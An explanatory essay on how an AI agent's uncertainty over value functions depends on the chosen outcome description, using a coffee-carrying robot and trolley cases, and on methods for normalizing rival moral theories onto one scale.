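# Choosing the outcome description over which an AI's uncertain values are defined

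## How uncertainty about values is modelled, and what the model takes as given

An artificial agent needs some way to rank the results of its actions, and its builders are often unsure which ranking is right. They may disagree about ethics or not know what a particular user wants. A common response is to give the agent several candidate rankings, assign each a probability, and have it pick the action with the best weighted average score. Philosophers developed this scheme for people in moral doubt, and engineers who teach robots from human feedback use a similar one. In both fields, every candidate scores results that somebody has already described in one fixed vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary comes before the probabilities and can change what the agent does.

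### The parts of the model

An outcome is a possible result of acting, either an end state or the whole course of events leading to it. The outcome description is the set of facts about an outcome that its score may depend on. In engineering, the description is usually a feature map, written φ, which is a function that turns a state or a course of events into a list of numbers. Each number is a feature, such as the distance to a person. A value function takes the described outcome and returns a score. The agent's credence in a value function is the probability it gives to that function being the right one.

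MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the philosophical version. A decision-maker faces a set of mutually exclusive options and has some credence in each of several moral theories. Each theory rates the options by their choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where the ratings are numbers that one can compare across theories, the book recommends the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness:

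EC(A) = C₁·CW₁(A) + C₂·CW₂(A) + … = Σᵢ Cᵢ·CWᵢ(A)

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the score that theory i gives to option A.

A simpler rule would be to follow whichever theory has the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject it, partly because of cases like that of Susan, a doctor who can give a drug to a human, to a chimpanzee, or half to each. She is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters a great deal or not at all. Treating only one patient is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting the drug looks sensible because it is only slightly wrong on both views, but neither view ranks it first. The simpler rule also depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If she then distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30%, under this rule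 she must follow the rival, even though the two versions agree about the case at hand.

The weighted sum does not have this defect, since two half-shares of the same score add up to the whole. But it can still change when the options themselves are described differently.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied the formula to agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They gave each theory its own choice-worthiness function over a state, an action and the state that follows. In the simplest version of their method, the agent's reward is the sum of these functions' values, weighted by the credence in each theory. They tested their methods in small grid worlds built on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. The agent's input lists the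 object on each tile, the number of people on the main track and the current credences. They code utilitarianism as counting all harms and deontology as counting only the harms that the agent causes. Both theories can be defined over that input, but a theory on which the bystanders' ages mattered could not be, because the input doesn't include ages.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) starts from a credence-weighted combination of ethical theories, elicited on simulated scenarios, and addresses how to adjust the credences once an AI agent is in use. Consequentialist theories, for instance, perform poorly when computing resources are short.

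### A robot carrying coffee

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used a simulated scene like this, with four features that matter to the task: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The version below records tilt instead of uprightness.

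Their reward is linear, as in much of robotics. Each feature has a weight, positive if more of it is good and negative if more of it is bad. The score of a moment is the sum of weights times features, and the score of a path is the total over its moments:

R(path) = Σₜ w·φ(sₜ) = w·φ(path)

Here sₜ is the state at moment t, w is the list of weights, and φ(path) is the list of feature totals along the path.

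In this example, the robot logs three moments on each of two paths, measuring distance in steps of 25 centimetres and tilt in steps of ten degrees. The wide path stays 50 centimetres from the laptop, but the arm has to stretch, and the cup tips by thirty degrees at the midpoint. The level path passes 25 centimetres from the laptop, and the cup tips by only ten degrees. The robot has two candidate weightings and gives each a credence of one half. In both, distance to the laptop and distance to the person each have a weight of +1, and height has a weight of −1. Tilt has a weight of −1 in the relaxed weighting and −4 in the strict one.

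| | Wide path | Level path |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop, total | 6 | 3 |
| Distance to person, total | 6 | 6 |
| Height above table, total | 3 | 3 |
| Tilt, total | 3 | 1 |
| Score, relaxed weighting | 6 | 5 |
| Score, strict weighting | −3 | 2 |
| Average at equal credence | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Score without the tilt feature, either weighting | 9 | 6 |

The level path scores higher, 3.5 to 1.5. The wide path scores one point higher under the relaxed weighting, but the level path scores five points higher under the strict one, so the robot would take the wide path only if it were more than five-sixths sure of the relaxed weighting.

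Removing tilt from the feature map makes the two weightings identical. Both give the wide path 9 and the level path 6, so the robot takes the wide path, which is more likely to spill the coffee. The robot is also certain that this is right. It was previously uncertain about how much spilling matters, and it lost that uncertainty without receiving any evidence.

Adding more candidate lists of weights would not make up for leaving tilt out of the features. Two runs of the level path might differ only in whether the cup is upside down. Without tilt, they have the same feature totals, so every list of weights gives them the same score, and any average of those scores is also the same for both. Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function would not help either. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a finite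 feature set limits the rewards a robot can learn, however expressive the function on top of it, even if that function is a neural network.

### What the uncertainty ranges over

In the standard set-up, the agent is uncertain about the weights but not about the feature map φ. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), the robot is given φ and must learn the weights. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) also treats the reward as a function on the robot's own representation, and calls it unrealistic to expect designers to list in advance every feature that may matter to a person.

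The convention has exceptions. Bobu and colleagues cite a 2013 work by Choi and Kim that infers the parameters of the features together with those of the reward. Mehta and Losey themselves replace the hand-made features with a neural network trained on the robot's raw state, which in their example is the positions of its joints and of objects. These methods loosen the constraint, but the description of the state stays fixed. If it contains only positions, it leaves out how hot the coffee is, and learning from it cannot add that information.

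A robot can sometimes be usefully uncertain about something its designer never considered, provided the outcome description can represent it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava. The method treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward weights. Because the designer's test world contained no lava, the robot remains uncertain about lava's weight and, if cautious, goes around it. In the simplest version of the experiment, the feature map already includes an indicator for lava. In the harder versions, the designer builds no such indicator, and the robot has to reason from its raw observations, in which lava still looks different from grass.

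### Why the scores need a common scale

The coffee example averaged the two weightings as if a point on one were worth a point on the other. Many value functions do not guarantee this equivalence. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories that fix only the ratios between differences in choice-worthiness. If the function CW represents such a theory, so does k·CW + c, for any positive k and any c, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature.

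Adding 100 to both relaxed scores raises both averages by 50, so moving the zero point doesn't affect which path is chosen. But changing the unit can reverse the choice, even though the relaxed weighting still ranks the paths as before. For example, multiplying the relaxed scores by ten, to 60 and 50, makes the averages 28.5 for the wide path and 26 for the level one, so the wide path is now chosen.

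Multiplying by ten isn't justified in the robot's case, because both weightings score a step away from the laptop at +1, and that shared score puts them on a common scale. Rival moral theories often don't agree on the worth of any feature in the description. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the problem with a trolley case. Under utilitarianism, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores minus the number of people on the main track. Under deontology, the scores are −1 and 0, but −10 and 0 would express the same preferences. With five people on the track and equal credence in the two theories, the first deontology scores give averages of −1 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent diverts the trolley. With the second, the average for diverting drops to −5.5, so the agent does nothing. Variance normalization, which rescales each theory so that its scores have the same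 spread, gave the same decisions with either set of scores.

### Learning the weights from people

So far the two weightings have come from nowhere. In practice a robot gets its credences from what people do. Mehta and Losey distinguish three kinds of input. In a demonstration the person guides the arm through the whole task. In a correction she pushes or twists it during part of its own attempt. In a comparison she watches several paths and ranks them. If the three are independent given the weights, one formula combines them:

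P(w | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | w)·P(C | w)·P(Q | w)·P(w)

D, C and Q stand for the demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. P(w) is the credence in the weights before observing any of them, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Each term needs a model of how people behave, given what they want. For demonstrations, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the usual assumption that people are approximately rational, so the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. It then adds a separate attention level for each feature. If a person pays no attention to the laptop while demonstrating, her paths pass it at varying distances, and the robot cannot tell from the data whether she does not care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

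Corrections can update the weights more directly. In the method that Bobu and colleagues describe, the robot compares the feature totals of its planned path with those of the path the user pushed it into, and shifts the weights in the direction of the difference. Suppose the user straightens the cup without moving it. The tilt total falls and the other totals stay the same, so the weight on tilt becomes more negative. If the feature map leaves out tilt, the difference is zero and the robot learns nothing from the push.

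For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another rises with the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B | w) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Two paths with equal rewards each have a one-half chance of being picked. Suppose the robot shows the user its two paths and she picks the level one. The probability of that choice is about 0.27 under the relaxed weighting, where the level path scores one point lower than the other, and about 0.99 under the strict weighting, where it scores five points higher. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the strict weighting rises from 0.5 to about 0.79.

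Without tilt in the outcome description, the level path scores three points lower on both weightings, and her answer has a probability of about 0.05 on each. The credences therefore don't change, and her answer looks like a mistake. If the robot were also uncertain about the weight on the laptop, the result would be worse, because it would take her answer as a sign that she does not mind coffee near the laptop. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, object more generally that methods that keep a full probability distribution over objectives still infer which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is. In their example, a user keeps trying to bring the robot's cup closer to the table, but the robot cannot represent her as caring about distance to the table.

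### Where the description enters

The description affects normalization, aggregation and learning. Normalization measures how far apart a value function's scores lie, which depends partly on the features. The gap between the two paths is five times as large on the strict weighting as on the relaxed one if tilt is a listed feature, and the gaps are equal if it isn't. In aggregation, the weighted sum runs over the options the designer has listed separately, so it matters whether two results that differ slightly count as one option or two. In learning, a person's answer can change only the weights of recorded features, even if she had something else in mind when she gave it.

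## Deciding what the description records, and in whose terms

Leaving tilt out of the coffee robot's features erased a disagreement between two weightings. To catch such an omission before the robot runs, a designer needs a standard for descriptions. A minimal one compares pairs of outcomes: if any theory in which the agent has some credence ranks one outcome above another, the two must get different descriptions. With Vᵢ(x) for the score that theory i gives to outcome x, and Cᵢ > 0,

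if Vᵢ(x) ≠ Vᵢ(y), then φ(x) ≠ φ(y).

One can write each theory's scores as a function of the description alone if and only if every pair passes this sufficiency test. In the upside-down cup example, a pair failed the test, so no such function existed.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, similarly wrote that the states in a decision problem "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes this line and points out that working through a decision can show that a detail is superfluous, such as a room temperature that stays the same whatever one does, but can never show that a detail is missing. So the designer has to check for missing details beforehand, by asking what each theory's scores depend on.

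### The trolley case with one number recorded

The trolley case has five people on the main track and one on the side track. If the designer records only the number of people harmed, the description is 1 for diverting the trolley and 5 for doing nothing.

Deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes, so it can't be written as a function of the number of people harmed. The designer might still try, because deontology scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0, which fits a function that returns −1 for one person harmed and 0 for five. But if the agent later does nothing while a trolley hits one person on the main track, the description is 1 again and the score should be 0, not −1. The function would also rank five people harmed above one even when the agent causes no harm, which no deontologist believes.

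Alternatively, the designer might reason that nothing in the record distinguishes harm by the agent from other harm, and give deontology a score of 0 everywhere. The theory is then indifferent between all options, and the credence in it counts for nothing. With credence p in deontology and 1 − p in utilitarianism, the averages are:

| | Divert | Do nothing | Choice at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harmed and harmed by the agent | −1 | −5(1 − p) | Do nothing (−0.5 against −1) |
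| Total harmed only | −(1 − p) | −5(1 − p) | Divert (−0.1 against −0.5) |

If the description includes both numbers, the agent does nothing whenever its credence in deontology is above 0.8. If it includes only the total, the agent diverts at any credence in deontology short of certainty, even 99%, because deontology then gives both options the same score. The 0.8 threshold depends on the units chosen for the two theories, but the second result does not, since rescaling equal scores leaves them equal. Variance normalization would not help, because deontology's scores now have no spread to rescale.

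### End states or whole histories

A description of how things end up can include how many people were harmed, but not who harmed them, because that depends on what happened earlier. To record who did, a designer can describe whole histories or add some information about the past to each state.

Robot rewards usually take the second route, since they add up scores for single moments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a reward cannot easily express a wish to keep a promise, because each state would have to contain all the relevant history. A household robot's state could include a marker meaning "promised to be back by noon", but only if someone had thought to record promises.

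A utility function over whole histories has no such limit, which makes it harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or her utility function may give a score of one to exactly this sequence of purchases. The second explanation fits the data perfectly but is useless for predicting what she will buy next time. They recommend intermediate formats, such as temporal logics, which state conditions on the order of events, and reward machines, which let the reward depend on the stage a task has reached.

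### Raw data, features, embeddings and written criteria

The designer must also decide what the description is made of. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers on this question in robotics. They start from a mismatch. A person judges a task using her own representation of it, φ_H, while the robot interprets her feedback as if it came from the robot's representation, φ_R. They propose to score the match as follows, with c as the price of each extra dimension:

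match = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − c·(number of dimensions of φ_R)

F is a linear translation from the robot's representation to the person's. It has to be linear because a complicated translation would take many labelled examples to learn. The first term is the sum of the best such translation's squared errors over all sequences of states. The second term discourages irrelevant features, which can correlate with the task in training and mislead the robot later.

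The first term is stricter than the sufficiency test. A designer could pass the test by giving every outcome a different serial number, but no linear rule can recover the distance to the laptop from a serial number. The second term can have the opposite effect, because dropping a feature improves the match if it adds less than c to the error, even if one theory depends entirely on that feature.

The first five rows of the table follow the review. The last covers a newer option.

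| Description | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Keeps everything the sensors pick up | Can take thousands of demonstrations per task; hard to inspect |
| List of features | Needs less data; easy to inspect | Misses whatever the designer forgot |
| Embedding learned without human labels | Compact; no labelling by users | Its dimensions may match no human concept |
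| Embedding learned with human supervision | More likely to capture what matters to people | More work for those people |
| Graph of objects and relations | Can express that the mug is on the table; easy to inspect | Laborious to build; possible links grow with the square of the number of objects |
| Written criteria scored by a language model | Can use words such as "honest" directly | Depends on how the model reads the words |

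An embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw data. Without human labels, the network learns to compute it by training on a practice task, such as reconstructing the camera image. The designer hopes that the numbers useful for that task also represent what people care about. Bobu and colleagues remark that designers then have to hand-craft practice tasks instead of features.

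Only a few studies have measured any of this. In one that the review covers, embeddings learned with supervision matched the human representation up to 60% better than raw observations did. In another, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Embeddings learned without supervision beat raw observations if their dimensions separated the relevant factors, and did significantly worse otherwise. None of these studies included graphs. Each also needed a stand-in for the human representation as a benchmark, so their results don't show what a designer should do when nobody knows which features matter.

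With written criteria, the designer writes questions such as "Does the answer admit what it leaves open?", a language model scores each outcome on each question, and the reward combines the scores. This is still a feature list, but a language model measures the features. The designer is no longer limited to features that a programmer can compute, but still has to think of the right questions. In the trolley case, the designer could ask "Did the agent cause the harm?", and the theory would then depend on how the model interprets "cause". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words because they have learned to imitate human text.

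### When the AI's features differ from the human's

An AI may track the world in variables that no person would use. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is harmless. Their set-up has a set Ω of features that the human cares about. The human's ontology is a function λ that takes a course of events ξ and returns the strength of each feature in it. The reward object R gives each feature a number for how much the human likes it. The return, the value of the whole course of events, is the weighted sum:

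G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω)·R(ω), summed over the features ω in Ω.

This has the same form as the coffee robot's reward, except that a feature may describe the whole history. Ordinary rewards for single moments are a special case in which each possible transition between states is a feature. The feature's strength is the number of times the transition occurs, with later occurrences counting for less if rewards are discounted.

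The human doesn't see λ(ξ). She sees an observation o, such as a video, and forms a belief ε(o) about the strength of each feature. Her feedback is the same weighted sum with beliefs in place of facts:

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω)·R(ω).

A belief model consists of the features, the ontology, the belief function and a set 𝒱 of reward objects that count as possible. An AI can have a belief model of its own, with different features and with functions λ̂ and ε̂. The AI's model covers the human's if, for every possible reward object of the human, the AI's model has one that gives the same return to every course of events and the same feedback on every observation. For this it is enough that a single linear translation Ψ exists with

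Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ, and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every o.

If the human's reward object could be any list of numbers, the condition is also necessary.

Three trolley events show how this works. In the first, the agent diverts the trolley and it hits one person on the side track. In the second, the agent does nothing and the trolley hits five people on the main track. In the third, the agent does nothing and the trolley hits one person on the main track. The human thinks in terms of who caused the harm, while the AI records how many people were harmed and on which track. The human's reward object is −3 for each person the agent harms and −1 for each person harmed otherwise.

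| Event | Human: by agent, otherwise | AI: total, on side track | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent diverts, one harmed | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −3 |
| 2. Agent does nothing, five harmed | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | −5 |
| 3. Agent does nothing, one harmed | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1 |

The translation sets harm by the agent equal to harm on the side track, and other harm equal to the total minus that. In the AI's features, the human's reward object becomes −1 for the total and −2 for the side track, which gives the same three returns. Covering applies to every possible reward object, so it also applies to those of rival theories. Utilitarianism becomes −1 for the total and 0 for the side track, and deontology becomes 0 and −1. If the AI recorded only the total, events 1 and 3 would have the same description and no translation could exist.

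The condition must hold for every event that can occur. Suppose a bystander can also pull the lever. If the bystander pulls it and one person on the side track is hit, the AI's features are still 1 and 1, but the human's are 0 and 1, so the translation fails. The same AI features could therefore work for one railway but not another.

The human's beliefs matter once the AI has to learn the reward object. Suppose she watches videos of the three events, and the lever is out of view in the first. She thinks the trolley was heading for that person anyway, so she believes that event's features are 0 and 1. Her feedback on the three events is −1, −5 and −1. An AI that matched these numbers to what actually happened would infer weights of −1 for the total and 0 for the side track, and conclude that she doesn't mind who causes the harm.

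An AI that modelled her beliefs would instead find that her feedback leaves the weight on agent-caused harm undetermined. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined. If Λ turns a reward object into returns and E turns it into feedback, the ambiguity is Λ(ker(E) ∩ 𝒱), the set of returns of all possible reward objects that make no difference to the feedback. They call the model complete when the ambiguity vanishes, which happens if the features of every course of events are a weighted sum of the features that the human believes in for some observations.

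In the example, one more video of event 1 with the lever in view is enough to determine both weights, even though the human is still wrong about the first video. For the new video, she believes the features are 1 and 0 and answers −3. If the AI's model is complete and covers the human's, every reward object that fits her feedback gives the correct returns.

To use this in practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the internal activations of a large AI model as λ̂. Researchers have found linear maps from such activations to features that people can interpret, which gives some reason to expect that a translation exists, and nobody would have to write it down. They call the modelling of beliefs the most speculative part, because ε̂ has to miss whatever the human misses. One of their ideas is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, and another is to use an earlier, less capable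 version of it. (A similar translation problem comes up when the AI's own picture of the world changes.)

They also mention a belief model that always represents the human's values perfectly. Its only feature is "goodness", whose strength in a course of events is the return. The model is useless because writing down its ontology requires already knowing the human's values.

### How finely to divide outcomes

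If missing features are so damaging, a designer may want to record every distinction anyone could draw. Philosophers have argued about whether this goes too far, mostly over a 1991 example by John Broome, which *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses at length. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. His preferences form a circle, so no assignment of scores to the three outcomes fits them.

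A finer description removes the circle in Maurice's preferences. If staying home after turning down Rome and staying home after turning down the mountains are different outcomes, he can rank the first highest and the second lowest, with Rome and mountaineering in between.

But the same move can make anyone's circular preferences consistent. Filipović describes Herb, who cares only about the return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes certain shares when certain others are on offer. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb is consistent too. If this move is always allowed, the demand for consistent preferences rules out nothing.

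Broome proposed to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would make staying home worse, so Maurice may split staying home into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Filipović argues that it is hard to say which differences qualify. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's dislikes don't, but if it doesn't count, Maurice has to ignore something he minds. Applying Broome's test seems to require already knowing which preferences are rational.

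Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory was never supposed to choose the description of outcomes. It takes a description that supposedly contains everything the person cares about and checks for consistency. Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop a separate theory for choosing the description. But Filipović points out that Herb's description passes on this approach, because Herb does care what else is on offer. Filipović suggests that we stop refining outcomes and accept that even the ban on circular preferences holds only in some domains.

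A designer who uses the sufficiency test has a somewhat easier problem than Broome, because the test refers to a list of theories the designer has already drawn up. The description includes the other options on the menu only if they matter under some theory with positive credence. This moves the judgment about what is worth caring about into the choice of theories, where people can at least inspect it. The full problem returns if the AI learns both the features and the scores from behaviour. Once the menu is a feature, every pattern of choices maximizes some score, as with the shopper and her apples, so the AI could never find that a person had made a mistake.

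### Small worlds

Even with a fixed list of theories, refining the description has no obvious end. Utilitarianism ranks two histories differently even if the only difference is one person's headache, so no practical feature map passes the sufficiency test completely. Designers can use the test to find large omissions, but they have to stop refining at some point.

Savage had the same problem, and restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, which are situations simple enough for a person to think through every consequence before acting. But each outcome in a small world groups together more detailed outcomes. The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of a woman deciding whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. The outcomes are life on the boat with storm damage, life on the boat without it, and life as usual in her home town.

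"Life on a boat, no storm damage" leaves out whether she has company. Suppose that life is worth 8 to her in company and 2 alone, so a designer who thinks the two equally likely values the description at 5. Suppose also that she can choose between a busy mooring, with a 90% chance of company, and a remote one, with a 10% chance. The true averages are 7.4 and 2.6, but the coarse description gives both moorings 5. If life as usual is worth 4, the designer would also wrongly rank the remote mooring above staying at home. The single number would be accurate only if the chance of company were the same whatever she did.

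Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Mamou contrasts with Savage's, deals with this by defining the value of a coarse outcome as the average value of the finer ones, weighted by their probabilities given the coarse one. Coarse and fine descriptions of a problem then lead to the same choice. But the agent needs the fine description to calculate the average, and under moral uncertainty it needs a separate average for each theory. For example, a theory on which company doesn't matter would give both moorings the same value.

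### Whether preferences are thick enough

So far each theory has been a set of scores, and in AI those scores usually come from preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much, because a preference only orders two options and doesn't include the reason for the ordering. People reason with richer concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. An AI that knows only the ordering is unlikely to extend it to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

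They raise the obvious reply themselves, which is to let the utility function take helpfulness and honesty as features. They see much merit in this but give two reasons why it isn't enough.

Evaluative concepts are not simple measurements. Whether a paper is novel depends on everything published before it, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. This is a reason to avoid short lists of sensor readings, but not to reject features in general, because a feature map can be any function of a course of events, including one that runs a simulation or queries a language model. Such features take a lot of computation and are easy to get wrong.

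The other reason is harder to answer. A utility function requires that any value can be traded off against any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. They would model her decision in three steps: evaluate the options by each value separately, combine those evaluations where possible, and then decide, with some pairs of options left unranked. Adding features to the description doesn't help here, because it can already include both freedom and security. She may still lack the rate of exchange between them that a weighted sum needs.

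## Putting rival value functions on one scale

An agent that is unsure between two value functions needs a rate of exchange to combine them, just as a person needs one to add up freedom and security. Choosing a rate only because it looks natural can settle every decision in favour of one function.

MacAskill and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. The policy is better under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and worse under average utilitarianism. If one unit of total happiness counts the same as one unit of average happiness, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% sure of average utilitarianism. If the agent instead scales the theories so that their stakes are equal in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, it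 would follow average utilitarianism in almost every real decision, even if it had far more credence in total utilitarianism.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scale that avoids both results. They start from a principle of equal say, which requires that theories in which the agent has equal credence have equal influence over its decisions. Their methods rescale each theory's scores so that some statistic, such as the range, is the same for every theory.

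One objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps the agent should represent it as having low stakes. The three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. But they think it matters both when there is no fact about how two theories compare and when a theory with a minuscule credence and enormous stakes would otherwise decide everything.

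Normalizing can destroy information when value functions already share a scale, as the coffee robot's two weightings did. Giving them equal spread over the two paths would mean the robot needed a credence of only one half in the relaxed weighting to choose the wide path, instead of five-sixths. That would treat spilling as if it mattered no more on the strict weighting than on the relaxed one. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this loss by keeping comparable theories on their common scale and normalizing them as a group against the rest.

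### Ways to measure spread

Let V(x) be a theory's score for option x, and p(x) the weight of that option, with all weights adding up to 1. If every option counts equally, each of n options has weight 1/n. The mean score is m = Σ p(x)·V(x). The four main methods equalize these quantities:

- Range: max V − min V
- Variance: Σ p(x)·(V(x) − m)²
- Mean absolute difference: Σ p(x)·p(y)·|V(x) − V(y)|, over all pairs
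- Median deviation: Σ p(x)·|V(x) − median of V|

To normalize, the agent divides each theory's scores by their spread. To equalize variance, it divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A theory that scores all options equally has no spread, so the agent leaves its scores unchanged.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000. Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice was arbitrary and asked why one shouldn't instead equalize the gap between the maximum and the mean. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's utilities, using a method that amounts to equalizing the gap between the mean and the minimum.

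Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that some methods treat theories more equally than others, and they compare four types of theory. The scores below are invented to fit their descriptions of these types, and cover ten equally weighted options.

| Theory | Range | Max − mean | Standard deviation | Mean absolute difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar: five at 1, five at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
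| Outlier: one at 1, eight at 0.5, one at 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Top-heavy: nine at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Bottom-heavy: one at 1, nine at 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

Because the agent divides by these numbers, a theory with a smaller number has more influence. The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, so giving them equal influence should put them on the same scale. Sepielli's alternative makes the top-heavy theory's gaps nine times as large as the bottom-heavy theory's, and Sen's method has the opposite bias.

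Range normalization handles the mirror images correctly but gives too much influence to bipolar theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalization, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as condemning ten billion people to agony on the utilitarian one, so she mustn't lie, even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

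The other three methods all shrink the bipolar theory relative to the outlier theory, but by different amounts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have no clear intuition about which method is right.

### Two arguments for variance

To choose between them, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to make equal say precise. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. With n options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the indifferent theories form a diagonal line through it. The nearest point on the line has every coordinate equal to the theory's mean score. The distance is therefore

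√(Σ (V(x) − m)²),

which is proportional to the standard deviation. For example, a theory that scores two options at −4 and 1 has a standard deviation of 2.5, and a theory that scores them at 3 and 4 has one of 0.5. To give them equal say, the agent has to stretch the second theory's gap by a factor of five relative to the first's.

This argument depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the same reasoning leads to median deviation. If it is the largest single difference, the reasoning leads to range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct. Its main attraction is that it treats all directions in the space alike.

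Their other argument borrows from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote decides the election. Shifting a tiny amount of credence to theory T reverses the agent's overall ranking of two options only if they were almost tied. If we know nothing about that ranking beforehand, the chance of a reversal is proportional to the difference between T's scores for the two options. Giving every theory the same chance of changing the decision therefore means scaling the theories so that the mean absolute difference between options' scores is the same for each.

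But a theory's influence on a decision matters more when more is at stake. By utilitarian standards, deciding whether a million people die matters far more than deciding whether someone is pricked with a pin. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the chance of changing the decision by the improvement according to T. That improvement is also the difference between T's scores, so the product is the squared difference. Its average over all pairs is exactly twice the variance.

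The proof assumes that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. This is often false in practice, since an agent that can push a lever left can usually push it right too. Still, normalizing by variance is the only method that both arguments can support, so the paper tentatively favors it.

### Which options to count

A narrow method calculates the spread from the options in the present decision. A broad method uses all the decisions that the agent might face, weighted by their probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, partly because every narrow method can lead to cycles. Their example has three theories:

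| | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any narrow method gives each theory the same gap between them, so the agent chooses whichever option has more credence behind it. It chooses B over A and C over B, each with 0.7 of the credence, and A over C with 0.6.

The paper gives more weight to another problem, which is that a narrow method can't represent one theory having more at stake in a decision than another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian, but a narrow method gives both theories the same spread of values in every decision.

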